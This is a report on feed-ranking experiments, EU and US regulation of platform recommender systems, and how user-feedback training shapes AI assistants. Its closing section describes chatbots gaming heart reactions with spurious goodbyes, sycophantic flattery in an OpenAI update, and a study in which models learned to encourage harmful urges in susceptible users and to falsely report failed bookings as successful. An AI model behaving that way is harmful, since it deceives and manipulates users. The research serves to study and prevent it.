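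Language models could make new objectives easier to write, since an engineer can describe them in a prompt. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tried this on 9,848 recorded viewing sessions from 97 YouTube users. When they asked three models only to personalize the recommendations, two of them promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos to people who had watched such videos before. Asking the models to add variety and rank such videos lower substantially reduced the problem with all three. The resulting recommendations were less relevant than those from the first prompt but more relevant than those in YouTube's own order. Nobody saw the new recommendations, so their effect on watch time is unknown.

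### Experiments that did not change polarization

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to test several changes to Facebook and Instagram, including a chronological feed, a feed without reshared posts and one with fewer posts from like-minded sources. None had a detectable effect on polarization. The chronological feed sharply reduced the time people spent on both platforms.

Reducing posts from like-minded sources lowered time spent much less. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a fall of 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. People with this feed engaged less with like-minded posts in total, but they responded more often to the ones they still saw.

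In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 users to keep either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. Neither switch changed polarization.

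One reason for the difference is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the switch back to a chronological feed. A test that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss influence the algorithm has already had. This may help explain why Meta's tests found no change in political opinions, but it cannot explain why they found no change in polarization, because turning X's algorithm on did not affect polarization either.

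| Study | Platform and people | Length | Main result | Engagement or enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | X; 1,256 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party | Slightly less time and fewer likes with less hostility |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X; 9,386 | 6 months | Polarization down 0.027 standard deviations | −22, −12 and +19 seconds a day |
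| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X; 664 | 6 weeks | Anxiety and depression symptoms up 0.15 standard deviations | No shift to using the platforms on phones |
| Brady and colleagues | Bluesky; 2,000 | 8 weeks | Less toxic content with the representative feed | Enjoyment preserved |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X; 4,965 | 7 weeks | No change in polarization | Up 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm was turned on |

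Targeted changes reduce engagement far less than abandoning ranking altogether, but a company might still not accept the loss. For someone who spends 37 minutes a day on Facebook, a loss of 22 seconds is 1%. That is over three times the loss Meta measured when it hid like counts, a change it released only as an option.

### Dose, duration and what researchers measure

The experiments that reduced polarization mostly changed the kind of content that might cause it, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. This probably partly explains their different results, but the amount of content changed doesn't predict the size of the effect well. In the X experiments, removing 91% of hostile posts changed feelings by about as much as adding 23% more. Both estimates are imprecise, and the two changes aren't strictly comparable because the added posts all matched the reader's politics,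 while the removed ones came from both sides.

The length of the experiments explains less of the difference in their results. The experiment on X found an effect after a week, while Meta's tests found none after as long as three months. The six-month Challenge also found an effect, but it was no larger than the one on X. Stray and colleagues think the Challenge ran long enough for people to adjust to the new feeds.

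Some of the disagreement may be noise. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 17,000 people in each of two groups, or about 6,000 per group if people's answers before the experiment account for two-thirds of the variation. The Bluesky plan had 1,600 participants in three groups when a reviewer warned that effects in this field are usually much smaller than the 0.10 it could detect. Even the like-minded-sources study had a margin of error of 0.027 standard deviations for time spent. If its estimate for polarization was about as precise, it could easily have missed an effect like the Challenge's.

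The effects also depend on which outcome is measured. On X, demotion lowered anger by 5 points out of 100 while people were reading, but a survey after the experiment found no significant change in emotions. Feelings about the other party changed less than anger did, and broader outcomes such as empathy and support for violence did not measurably change in the Challenge. Specific beliefs may be easier to change. In a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people, simple changes to how posts were selected and ranked affected what participants believed, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026).

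None of these experiments tested a limit on dieting or self-harm content for teenagers. Their results on political hostility are a poor basis for predicting what such a limit would do.

### What an extension cannot show

An extension can rearrange only the posts it can obtain. In the Challenge, it worked with the top 30 to 50 items from each platform. To add hostile posts on X, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds. A platform could search its whole collection for better replacements, so it might be able to reduce harm with smaller trade-offs than outside experiments suggest.

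The extensions also worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the original feed on their phones. That probably makes the measured effects too small.

Creators had no reason to change their behaviour, because only a few thousand people saw the altered rankings. If X demoted outrage for everyone, politicians might post less of it or learn to word it so that the classifier missed it. Friends' behaviour could change as well. Stray and colleagues expect the responses of both creators and friends to increase the benefit, citing evidence that less polarized people share less polarizing content, but their experiment could not measure either.

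The experiments also barely test the effects of retraining, because X's models learn from all of its users and a small experiment hardly affects them. After a full launch, the models would train on reactions to the new feed, and a penalty that worked at first might become too weak or too strong. X also continues to personalize each participant's feed without data on which posts the extension moved. If people stop replying to hostile posts because they no longer see them, X may send fewer of them, which would make the penalty look more effective than it is.

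A platform could measure more of these effects by randomizing whole groups of connected users instead of individuals. Friends would then mostly see the same kind of ranking, and creators whose audiences are mostly in one group would have a reason to adapt. If the platform also trained separate ranking models for the treatment and control groups, it could measure the effects of retraining. Outside researchers using a browser extension cannot do this, because they would need nearly everyone in a group to install it.

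## What regulators and auditors require and have found

Regulators can, within limits, make a company hand over its data or change its design, which outside researchers cannot do. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the law that bears most directly on ranking. The European Commission enforces it against platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In 2026 the Commission challenged the feeds on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook under the DSA, but its findings are all still preliminary.

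### What the rules ask for

A law can set an outcome, such as a limit on how much harmful content people see. It can also specify part of the design, such as whether a feature is on by default, or require a process, such as an annual review.

Article 34 of the DSA is a process rule. It requires a platform to assess how its service could cause systemic harm, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The platform must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks, and it must consider the design of its recommender system. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. The word "effective" makes this a kind of outcome rule, but it resembles a constraint H(x) ≤ b in which the Act specifies neither the harm metric H nor the maximum level b. The platform makes the first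 proposal for both.

Article 37 also requires platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters their recommender systems use to rank content, and Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

British rules for children are more specific. The regulator Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act have applied since July 2025. Under these codes, services that pose a significant risk should keep pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds (an eligibility filter), and make other harmful content, such as violence and bullying, less prominent (a demotion). A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the Act's duties, but it may meet them in other ways. The data protection regulator has a separate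 children's code, under which services should turn off profiling for children by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, and protect children from harmful recommendations if they leave it on.

New York and California each passed a law in 2024 restricting what they call addictive feeds. Platforms generally may not use a minor's personal data to choose what the feed shows unless a parent consents, though they can still show posts from accounts the minor follows. The laws don't require the feed to be less harmful. A platform could comply by switching teenagers to a mostly chronological feed, which in Facebook's 2020 test raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources. Platforms can avoid some of that increase by continuing to demote harmful posts, which doesn't require data about the reader.

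| Rule | What it asks of a feed | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 34 | Assess the risks, including those from ranking | Process |
| DSA, Article 35 | Reduce the risks effectively | Outcome, with no stated level |
| DSA, Article 37 | Pay for an annual independent audit | Process |
| Ofcom's children's codes | Exclude the most harmful content and demote other harmful content | Design |
| British children's data code | Turn off profiling by default, with exceptions | Design |
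| New York and California laws | Get a parent's consent for personalized feeds | Design |

Britain's rule on the most harmful content comes closest to a numerical limit because it in effect permits none, but it does little about sequences of videos that are each acceptable on their own.

### Addictive design: TikTok in February, Meta in July

In its first case of the year, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations could harm its users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 6 February 2026). It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and thought its parental controls might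 not work because parents need time and skill to use them.

The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll "over time", adapt its recommender system, and introduce effective breaks, including at night. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every means available.

On 10 July the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Meta. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) adds that Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimizing formats such as reels and stories could encourage excessive use. It describes Meta's time-management tools as easy to dismiss, including those on by default for teenagers. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective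 breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

The Commission's point is that a tool meant to limit use should limit it. TikTok's own test supports the Commission's criticism, since its 60-minute prompt cut teenagers' average use by only about a minute and a half a day. In the American lawsuits, Meta has answered similar accusations by arguing that research shows no population-level effect on teenagers' mental health, which does not address the narrower question of whether these tools limit use.

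The demand for a less engagement-oriented recommender is much harder to interpret than the demand to turn off autoplay. Meta could reduce the weight on predicted comments by a tenth and call the result less engagement-oriented. Without a measure and a baseline, neither Meta nor the Commission could show whether that was enough.

### The November case against TikTok

The third case is the most relevant to ranking limits. On 6 November the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and mitigate the risk of "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said they knew of no comparable enforcement action by any regulator.

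The investigators deliberately studied only videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including the trends "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". With help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, they analysed about 20,000 videos and obtained internal documents and data. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. This is plausible, because investigators can test what the feed shows after a given user history without access to the underlying model. Outsiders can't yet judge how typical the tested histories were, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

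Isola identifies gaps in TikTok's own risk assessment. The assessment gives one set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which includes repeated exposure, long sessions, dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. A better safeguard against dangerous challenges could therefore lower the category's ratings even if runs of sad videos became longer. The assessment also gives little information about what people see after a first video on a theme, including how often similar videos follow and whether later ones are more extreme.

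The Commission acknowledged that TikTok had taken some measures to reduce harm but found them ineffective. Dispersion, TikTok's method of breaking up runs of similar videos, did not reduce repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while, according to Martin's account of the officials' briefing.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how its platform works (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. The company can now inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before making any final decision.

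### Why counting removals doesn't help

TikTok's assessment cites removals of rule-breaking videos as evidence for its safeguards, but the case is about videos that don't break the rules.

Suppose someone's next 50 videos include six dieting videos that break TikTok's rules and 14 that are allowed. TikTok removes the six, and the ranking fills the gaps with the next-best matches for this person, two of which are also about dieting. The removal count rises by six and the person is spared the worst videos, but the number of permitted dieting videos rises from 14 to 16. If dispersion then replaced ten of those 16 with videos about something else, the removal count would still be six, so no one can tell from that count whether dispersion is working.

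Isola adds that the assessment judges the tools TikTok gives its users by how many people adopt them, not by whether they reduce repetition.

TikTok may already have had better evidence about its main safeguard. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. An internal TikTok review found that he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Martin. US senators demanded answers from TikTok in August 2026.

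This holdout, which apparently included minors, should have produced the evidence missing from the risk assessment. If the changes worked, people in the control group would have seen longer runs of similar videos than other users, and with 10% of users in the group, TikTok could have measured even a small difference. If TikTok had shown that the changes worked, it would also have had little reason to keep withholding them from the control group.

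### Stated preferences against viewing time

The Commission objects to how TikTok's ranking score treats "not interested". According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the algorithm gives viewing time priority over people's choice to see less of something. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop basing recommendations on viewing time, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

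A simplified example shows how tapping "not interested" can fail to change a ranking. Suppose the system gives each video one point for every second it expects a person to watch, so a dieting video gets 30 points and a cooking video gets 18. The person taps "not interested" on dieting, which subtracts five points from dieting videos. The dieting video still ranks higher, by 25 to 18, because the tap would have to subtract more than 12 points to change the order.

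Even a strong tap's effect may wear off. If the tap subtracts 20 points at first, the dieting video falls to 10 and the cooking video ranks first. If the deduction halves every week, the dieting video is back at 20 after seven days and ranks first again. These numbers are invented, and TikTok hasn't published its real ones, but a score of this form would produce both failures the Commission describes.

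A larger deduction that doesn't fade would be the simplest remedy. Removing viewing time is a much bigger change, and it could mean two things. Under a strict reading, TikTok could not use what people watched in any way, so someone who never likes, follows or taps anything would get a barely personalized feed. The accounts in Amnesty International's tests mostly rewatched some videos and skipped others. They would have given such a system very little data, so their feeds would probably not have become as dark as they did.

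Under a looser reading, TikTok could no longer rank videos by how long it expects people to watch, but it could still use their viewing history to predict what they would say they want. Kuaishou and Meta already predict survey answers this way, and some prediction is hard to avoid because explicit answers are scarce. But a model that learns mainly from viewing could wrongly predict that people want more of what they watch compulsively. The Commission would need to say which reading it intends before anyone could check compliance.

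Neither version protects a teenager with an eating disorder who sincerely asks for dieting videos. That person would still need a limit on repetition. Stated preferences mainly help people who keep watching something they would rather not see, and nobody has published how many of TikTok's affected users are in that position.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September, would also turn part of its argument into law by prohibiting platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. The word "solely" could weaken it. In the example above, a score that subtracts one point for a tap doesn't rely solely on viewing time, even though the tap has no effect on what is recommended.

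### What the auditors tested

The annual audits are supposed to be an independent check before a case gets this far. In 2024, the first year, auditors examined 19 large platforms and search engines, and nearly all of their reports included negative conclusions, according to the Dutch magazine Compact. Each report contains separate conclusions on many obligations, so a platform can fail one over an incomplete document even if the auditor barely examined its feed.

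Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found most of the first audit reports unambitious. The large accounting firms that wrote most of them seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks in depth, especially those from recommender systems. Some reports usefully disclosed the benchmarks for compliance, but the platforms had defined these themselves, so an auditor may only be confirming that a company met a standard it chose.

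Much of the auditing of recommender systems concerned the duties to explain the main parameters and to offer a feed without profiling. In *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Chapman (2025) compares these audits to financial audits in which each accountant decides what to check and how. According to the summary published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, platforms and auditors defined key terms inconsistently and differed in how they assessed the systems' performance. The summary recommends clear definitions, more data and outcomes that others can verify.

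The duty to explain "main parameters" is hard to audit consistently. For a feed as complex as Facebook's, one auditor might accept a paragraph saying that the ranking depends on past activity, while another might ask for the weights. Both could conclude that Meta complies, but only the second would have learned how much a predicted comment counts relative to a predicted complaint. Even a perfect explanation would not show how many similar videos a teenager sees in a row.

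A more demanding auditor could count those runs for teenagers with and without the platform's safeguard. The auditor would not need to judge the company's intentions or read its ranking code.

Platforms also choose and pay their auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers and reached unfavourable conclusions on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired another firm, BDO, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Companies can change auditors for ordinary reasons, but other auditors may well conclude that they will lose clients if they are critical.

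### The American trials

In the United States, juries have begun to decide whether platform design caused harm. On 24 March 2026, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law in a case about children's safety. The next day, another jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features, according to Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled with the plaintiff in that second case before trial. In May, the first case brought by a school district also ended in settlements, and TikTok later settled with Alabama. European officials said the Alabama settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own November case.

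A verdict of this kind makes a company pay for past harm but doesn't require a particular design or process, so the company decides what to change. Damages therefore work more like a penalty in a ranking score than like a constraint, because a company can keep a harmful feature if it earns more than the damages cost. This makes the number of similar claims matter at least as much as the size of any one award.

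The March verdict is also limited evidence about ranking. A civil jury decides whether a product more likely than not contributed to one person's injuries, and it considers features such as autoplay and notifications along with recommendations. It doesn't estimate how much harm a different ranking would have prevented, or for how many people.

### Vague standards, lawful speech and disputed evidence

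In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Julian Morgan sets out how TikTok and Meta can argue that the DSA didn't make their obligations clear. A public authority may punish a company for breaking a rule only if the rule was clear enough for the company to foresee the breach, but the Act doesn't define addictive design and never mentions infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission could have issued guidelines on such risks under Article 35(3), after a public consultation, as it did under another article for the protection of minors. Morgan supports action against compulsive design but thinks the lack of guidelines could decide the cases in court.

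The objection is stronger for some demands than for others. Article 35 lists adapting recommender systems as an example of mitigation, so TikTok had reason to expect the Commission to examine its feed. But it could not have worked out from the Act that it should stop using viewing time. A published limit on repetition would be fairer to the company and easier to audit, though platforms might then aim just below the limit, and lawmakers would have to update it as feeds changed.

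What counts as harm is also vague, because the Act doesn't define wellbeing. Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri, whose analysis reports the March verdict, suggest a two-part test. A regulator would first look for "attention abuse", using measures such as time spent, loss of control over time, and the intensity of what people see. It would then ask whether this harms people's autonomy, health or participation in social life. The test includes things a platform can measure but gives no thresholds, so the hardest decision, where to set them, would remain.

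The Commission may be able to change the feeds without winning in court. Morgan points out that a preliminary finding puts pressure on a company to offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Without commitments, the process is slow. The Commission fined X about 17 months after its preliminary findings. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027, Meta in December 2027 and TikTok's repeated recommendations in April 2028, with appeals to follow.

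The November case raises concerns about speech even though it doesn't require TikTok to remove anything. A limit on sad videos will reduce the audience for people who talk about grief or recovery as well as for those who glorify despair. Rules that apply regardless of a video's theme, such as a stronger "not interested" button or a compulsory break, avoid this problem. Most of the Commission's proposed changes are of this kind, although its account of the harm depends on particular themes.

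In the United States, regulating feeds raises a constitutional question about free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, but did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A feed with a harm penalty may therefore have a stronger claim to protection than one that only maximizes engagement. In September 2025, a federal appeals court allowed most of California's law to stand but blocked its provision on like counts.

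The dispute about mental health is partly about what each law requires someone to prove. Baranowska and Malgieri warn against both claiming that social media simply causes illness and demanding a clinical diagnosis in every case. Because the DSA concerns risks, the Commission has to show that the risk is real and that TikTok's measures were inadequate, but not that TikTok made a particular person ill.

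The published experiments on re-ranked feeds give the Commission limited help, because none tested how runs of dieting or self-harm videos affect teenagers. Deliberately showing teenagers more of these runs would be unethical, but an experiment could ethically show them fewer. The Commission has asked TikTok to test its algorithm regularly. A randomized test of a stricter repetition limit, with wellbeing as one of the outcomes, would supply evidence that neither the Commission nor TikTok has made public.

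## How user feedback trains AI assistants, and what has gone wrong

A feed ranks posts that other people wrote, while an AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes its own answers. Users' ratings therefore affect an assistant mainly through training, which changes what it is likely to write. Developers also use ratings to decide which new version to launch, much as platforms do with changes to a feed.

### From a thumbs-up to a new model

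OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large amount of text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

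Such signals often come from a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare two answers to the same prompt. The reward model learns a score R for each answer so that:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, raters prefer A 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, they prefer it 88% of the time. Thumbs and heart reactions don't come in pairs, because a user normally sees only one answer. A developer can instead train a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up, as a feed's models predict the chance of a like.

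The developer then trains the assistant to maximize:

average R − β × (distance from the starting model)

The second term discourages strange answers that happen to score well. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to one, much like the second stage of Kuaishou's method. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 5% of its answers to some prompt, and the reward model scores flattery one point above candour. The flattering share rises to 28% with β = 0.5 and to 89% with β = 0.2. A modest bias in the ratings can therefore make flattery the usual response, even if the starting model rarely flatters.

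Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

### Meta's heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, on heart reactions. Users can give a heart by pressing and holding an answer, and they do so for about 0.1% of answers. The team chose hearts partly because they were linked with retention. When the share of a new user's first-day answers that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that hearts measure something that makes users return, since people who already like chatbots may both give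 more hearts and come back more often.

The team trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to stop the release of versions that users would like less, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Like TikTok's limit on lost viewing time, such a rule could block a safety improvement that users dislike. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart to an assistant that turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias.

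Training combined three reward models, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and a varying weight on hearts. The assistant wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one. Meta then tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
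| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28% gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. That gain is much more certain than the moderate version's, which has a margin of error running from 0.7% to 18.7%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while Meta randomized users, and one user may give several hearts.

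The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores fell by about the same amount in both new versions.

People often give a heart as they leave, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version also exploited this pattern by saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving, sometimes in every message, especially when their intent was unclear. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

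The heart predictor became less accurate once training favoured whatever scored well, as a harm classifier does when used in a ranking. Han and colleagues controlled the problem by testing several weights and preferring a low one. They suggest that future work optimize for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should allow a goodbye only where it makes sense.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

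OpenAI had a broader version of this problem with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

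The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one. One change then adds 0.6 points for flattery, and another adds 0.5. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, but with both, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.1 points. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

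OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on malicious users and severe risks. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

The A/B test was a poor check because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more and then do better in a test that counts them. OpenAI's expert testers came closest to an independent check. Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

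By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but it may not help someone who comes to depend on the assistant, because that person could stay satisfied for months.

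In its later account, OpenAI went further and committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is an indirect measure or a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. The rule addresses the mistake OpenAI made in April, but it sets no numerical threshold, so its strength depends on whoever weighs testers' doubts against users' approval.

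Both accounts come from the company itself. Neither measures how much more sycophantic the model became or isolates the effect of the thumbs signal.

### Assistants that single out susceptible users

A sycophantic update that affects everyone is easy to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings could produce harm that reaches only a few people. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

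In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as to take drugs or steal. When all the users rewarded the chatbot for supporting the urge, it learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give appropriate advice to the rest. Suppose, for simplicity, that susceptible users reward only encouragement and everyone else rewards only caution. A chatbot that always urges caution would please 98% of users, but one that tells the two groups apart would please everyone and so earn more reward.

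The chatbot could identify these users because their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on it. This cue was unrealistically clear, but the targeting also appeared when the descriptions did not reveal gullibility. A real assistant can pick up similar cues from a conversation or memory. Paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model, so training on their judgments gives it less opportunity to target individuals.

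In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Reporting the failure earned poor ratings, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers tried to prevent this by having a second language model remove problematic conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped making the false claim but switched to a deception that was harder to recognize, steering people away from booking by, for instance, raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

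Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to make the therapy chatbot safer, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, though it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful models. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as it had before training on user feedback, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

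Similar behaviour appeared in Google's open Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But no real users took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected harmful strategies to be rewarded. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation that common tests can miss, but not how often this happens in commercial assistants. The GPT-4o episode involved real users, but the harm OpenAI described was a general change in behaviour, not one targeted at particular users.

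### How sycophantic the models are

Sycophancy also has sources other than user ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes an analysis of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose between pairs of answers. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Williams and colleagues used HH-RLHF as one of their two safety training datasets, which may be one reason the safety training helped so little.

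The same paper reports results from ELEPHANT, a 2025 test of how far models protect a user's "face", or favourable self-image. The 11 models tested did so 45 percentage points more often than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, they affirmed whichever side the user took. Protecting someone's feelings is not always wrong, so the 45-point gap partly measures tact. Affirming both sides of the same conflict is harder to defend, because the judgment then depends on who is asking. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may not describe current assistants.

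Training can raise or lower sycophancy. According to *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), sycophancy fell about tenfold from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B and rose 3.6-fold from Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B. The models in each pair share a base model and differ in their later training.

The researchers also trained two small models against sycophancy, using only 1,000 pairs of answers to trivia questions. The rate of sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in one model and from 52% to 28% in the other. The models' internal signals for sycophancy still overlapped with those for lying as much as before, so the training had changed their behaviour without removing the mechanism the researchers had identified. Later training might bring the sycophancy back. Trivia questions also have correct answers, so the improvement may not carry over to questions that don't, such as whether someone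 was right to leave a partner.

There is much less evidence on emotional reliance. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and promised to make this use a larger part of its safety work. Meta's experiment found the largest gains in hearts in this kind of conversation. Neither company reported measuring whether people became dependent.

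Ordinary engagement metrics would not show whether an assistant is helping or harming its users. Meta's new versions got more hearts while asking fewer questions and trying to end more conversations, so the number of messages might have fallen as approval rose. A person who returns every day could be getting useful help with work or withdrawing from friends. To find out which, a developer would have to follow people for months and ask about their lives outside the app.

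### Training with a limit on harm

With fixed reward weights, a large enough gain in approval can outweigh a loss of safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed weights with a constraint. Raters judged helpfulness and harmfulness separately, so clear instructions for a crime could rank high on both. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C, which gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

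Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every answer, Dai and colleagues limited the average:

maximize average R subject to average C + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. Training uses the Lagrangian to subtract λ times the cost from the reward, and it keeps updating λ:

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α × λ × (average C + d)

In the last of three training rounds, λ started at 1, with d = 3 and α = 0.04. If the average cost were −1, the expression in brackets would be 2, and one update would raise λ to 1.08. If the average cost were −5, λ would fall to 0.92. The penalty therefore grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below it.

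Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. Human raters also found the final model much more helpful. The constraint does not explain all of the improvement, because the starting model, Alpaca-7B, was unusually unsafe and the team added new adversarial prompts from the second round. The researchers also compared the adjustable λ more directly with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights sacrificed either safety or helpfulness, and even moderate ones improved the model less than the adjustable λ did.

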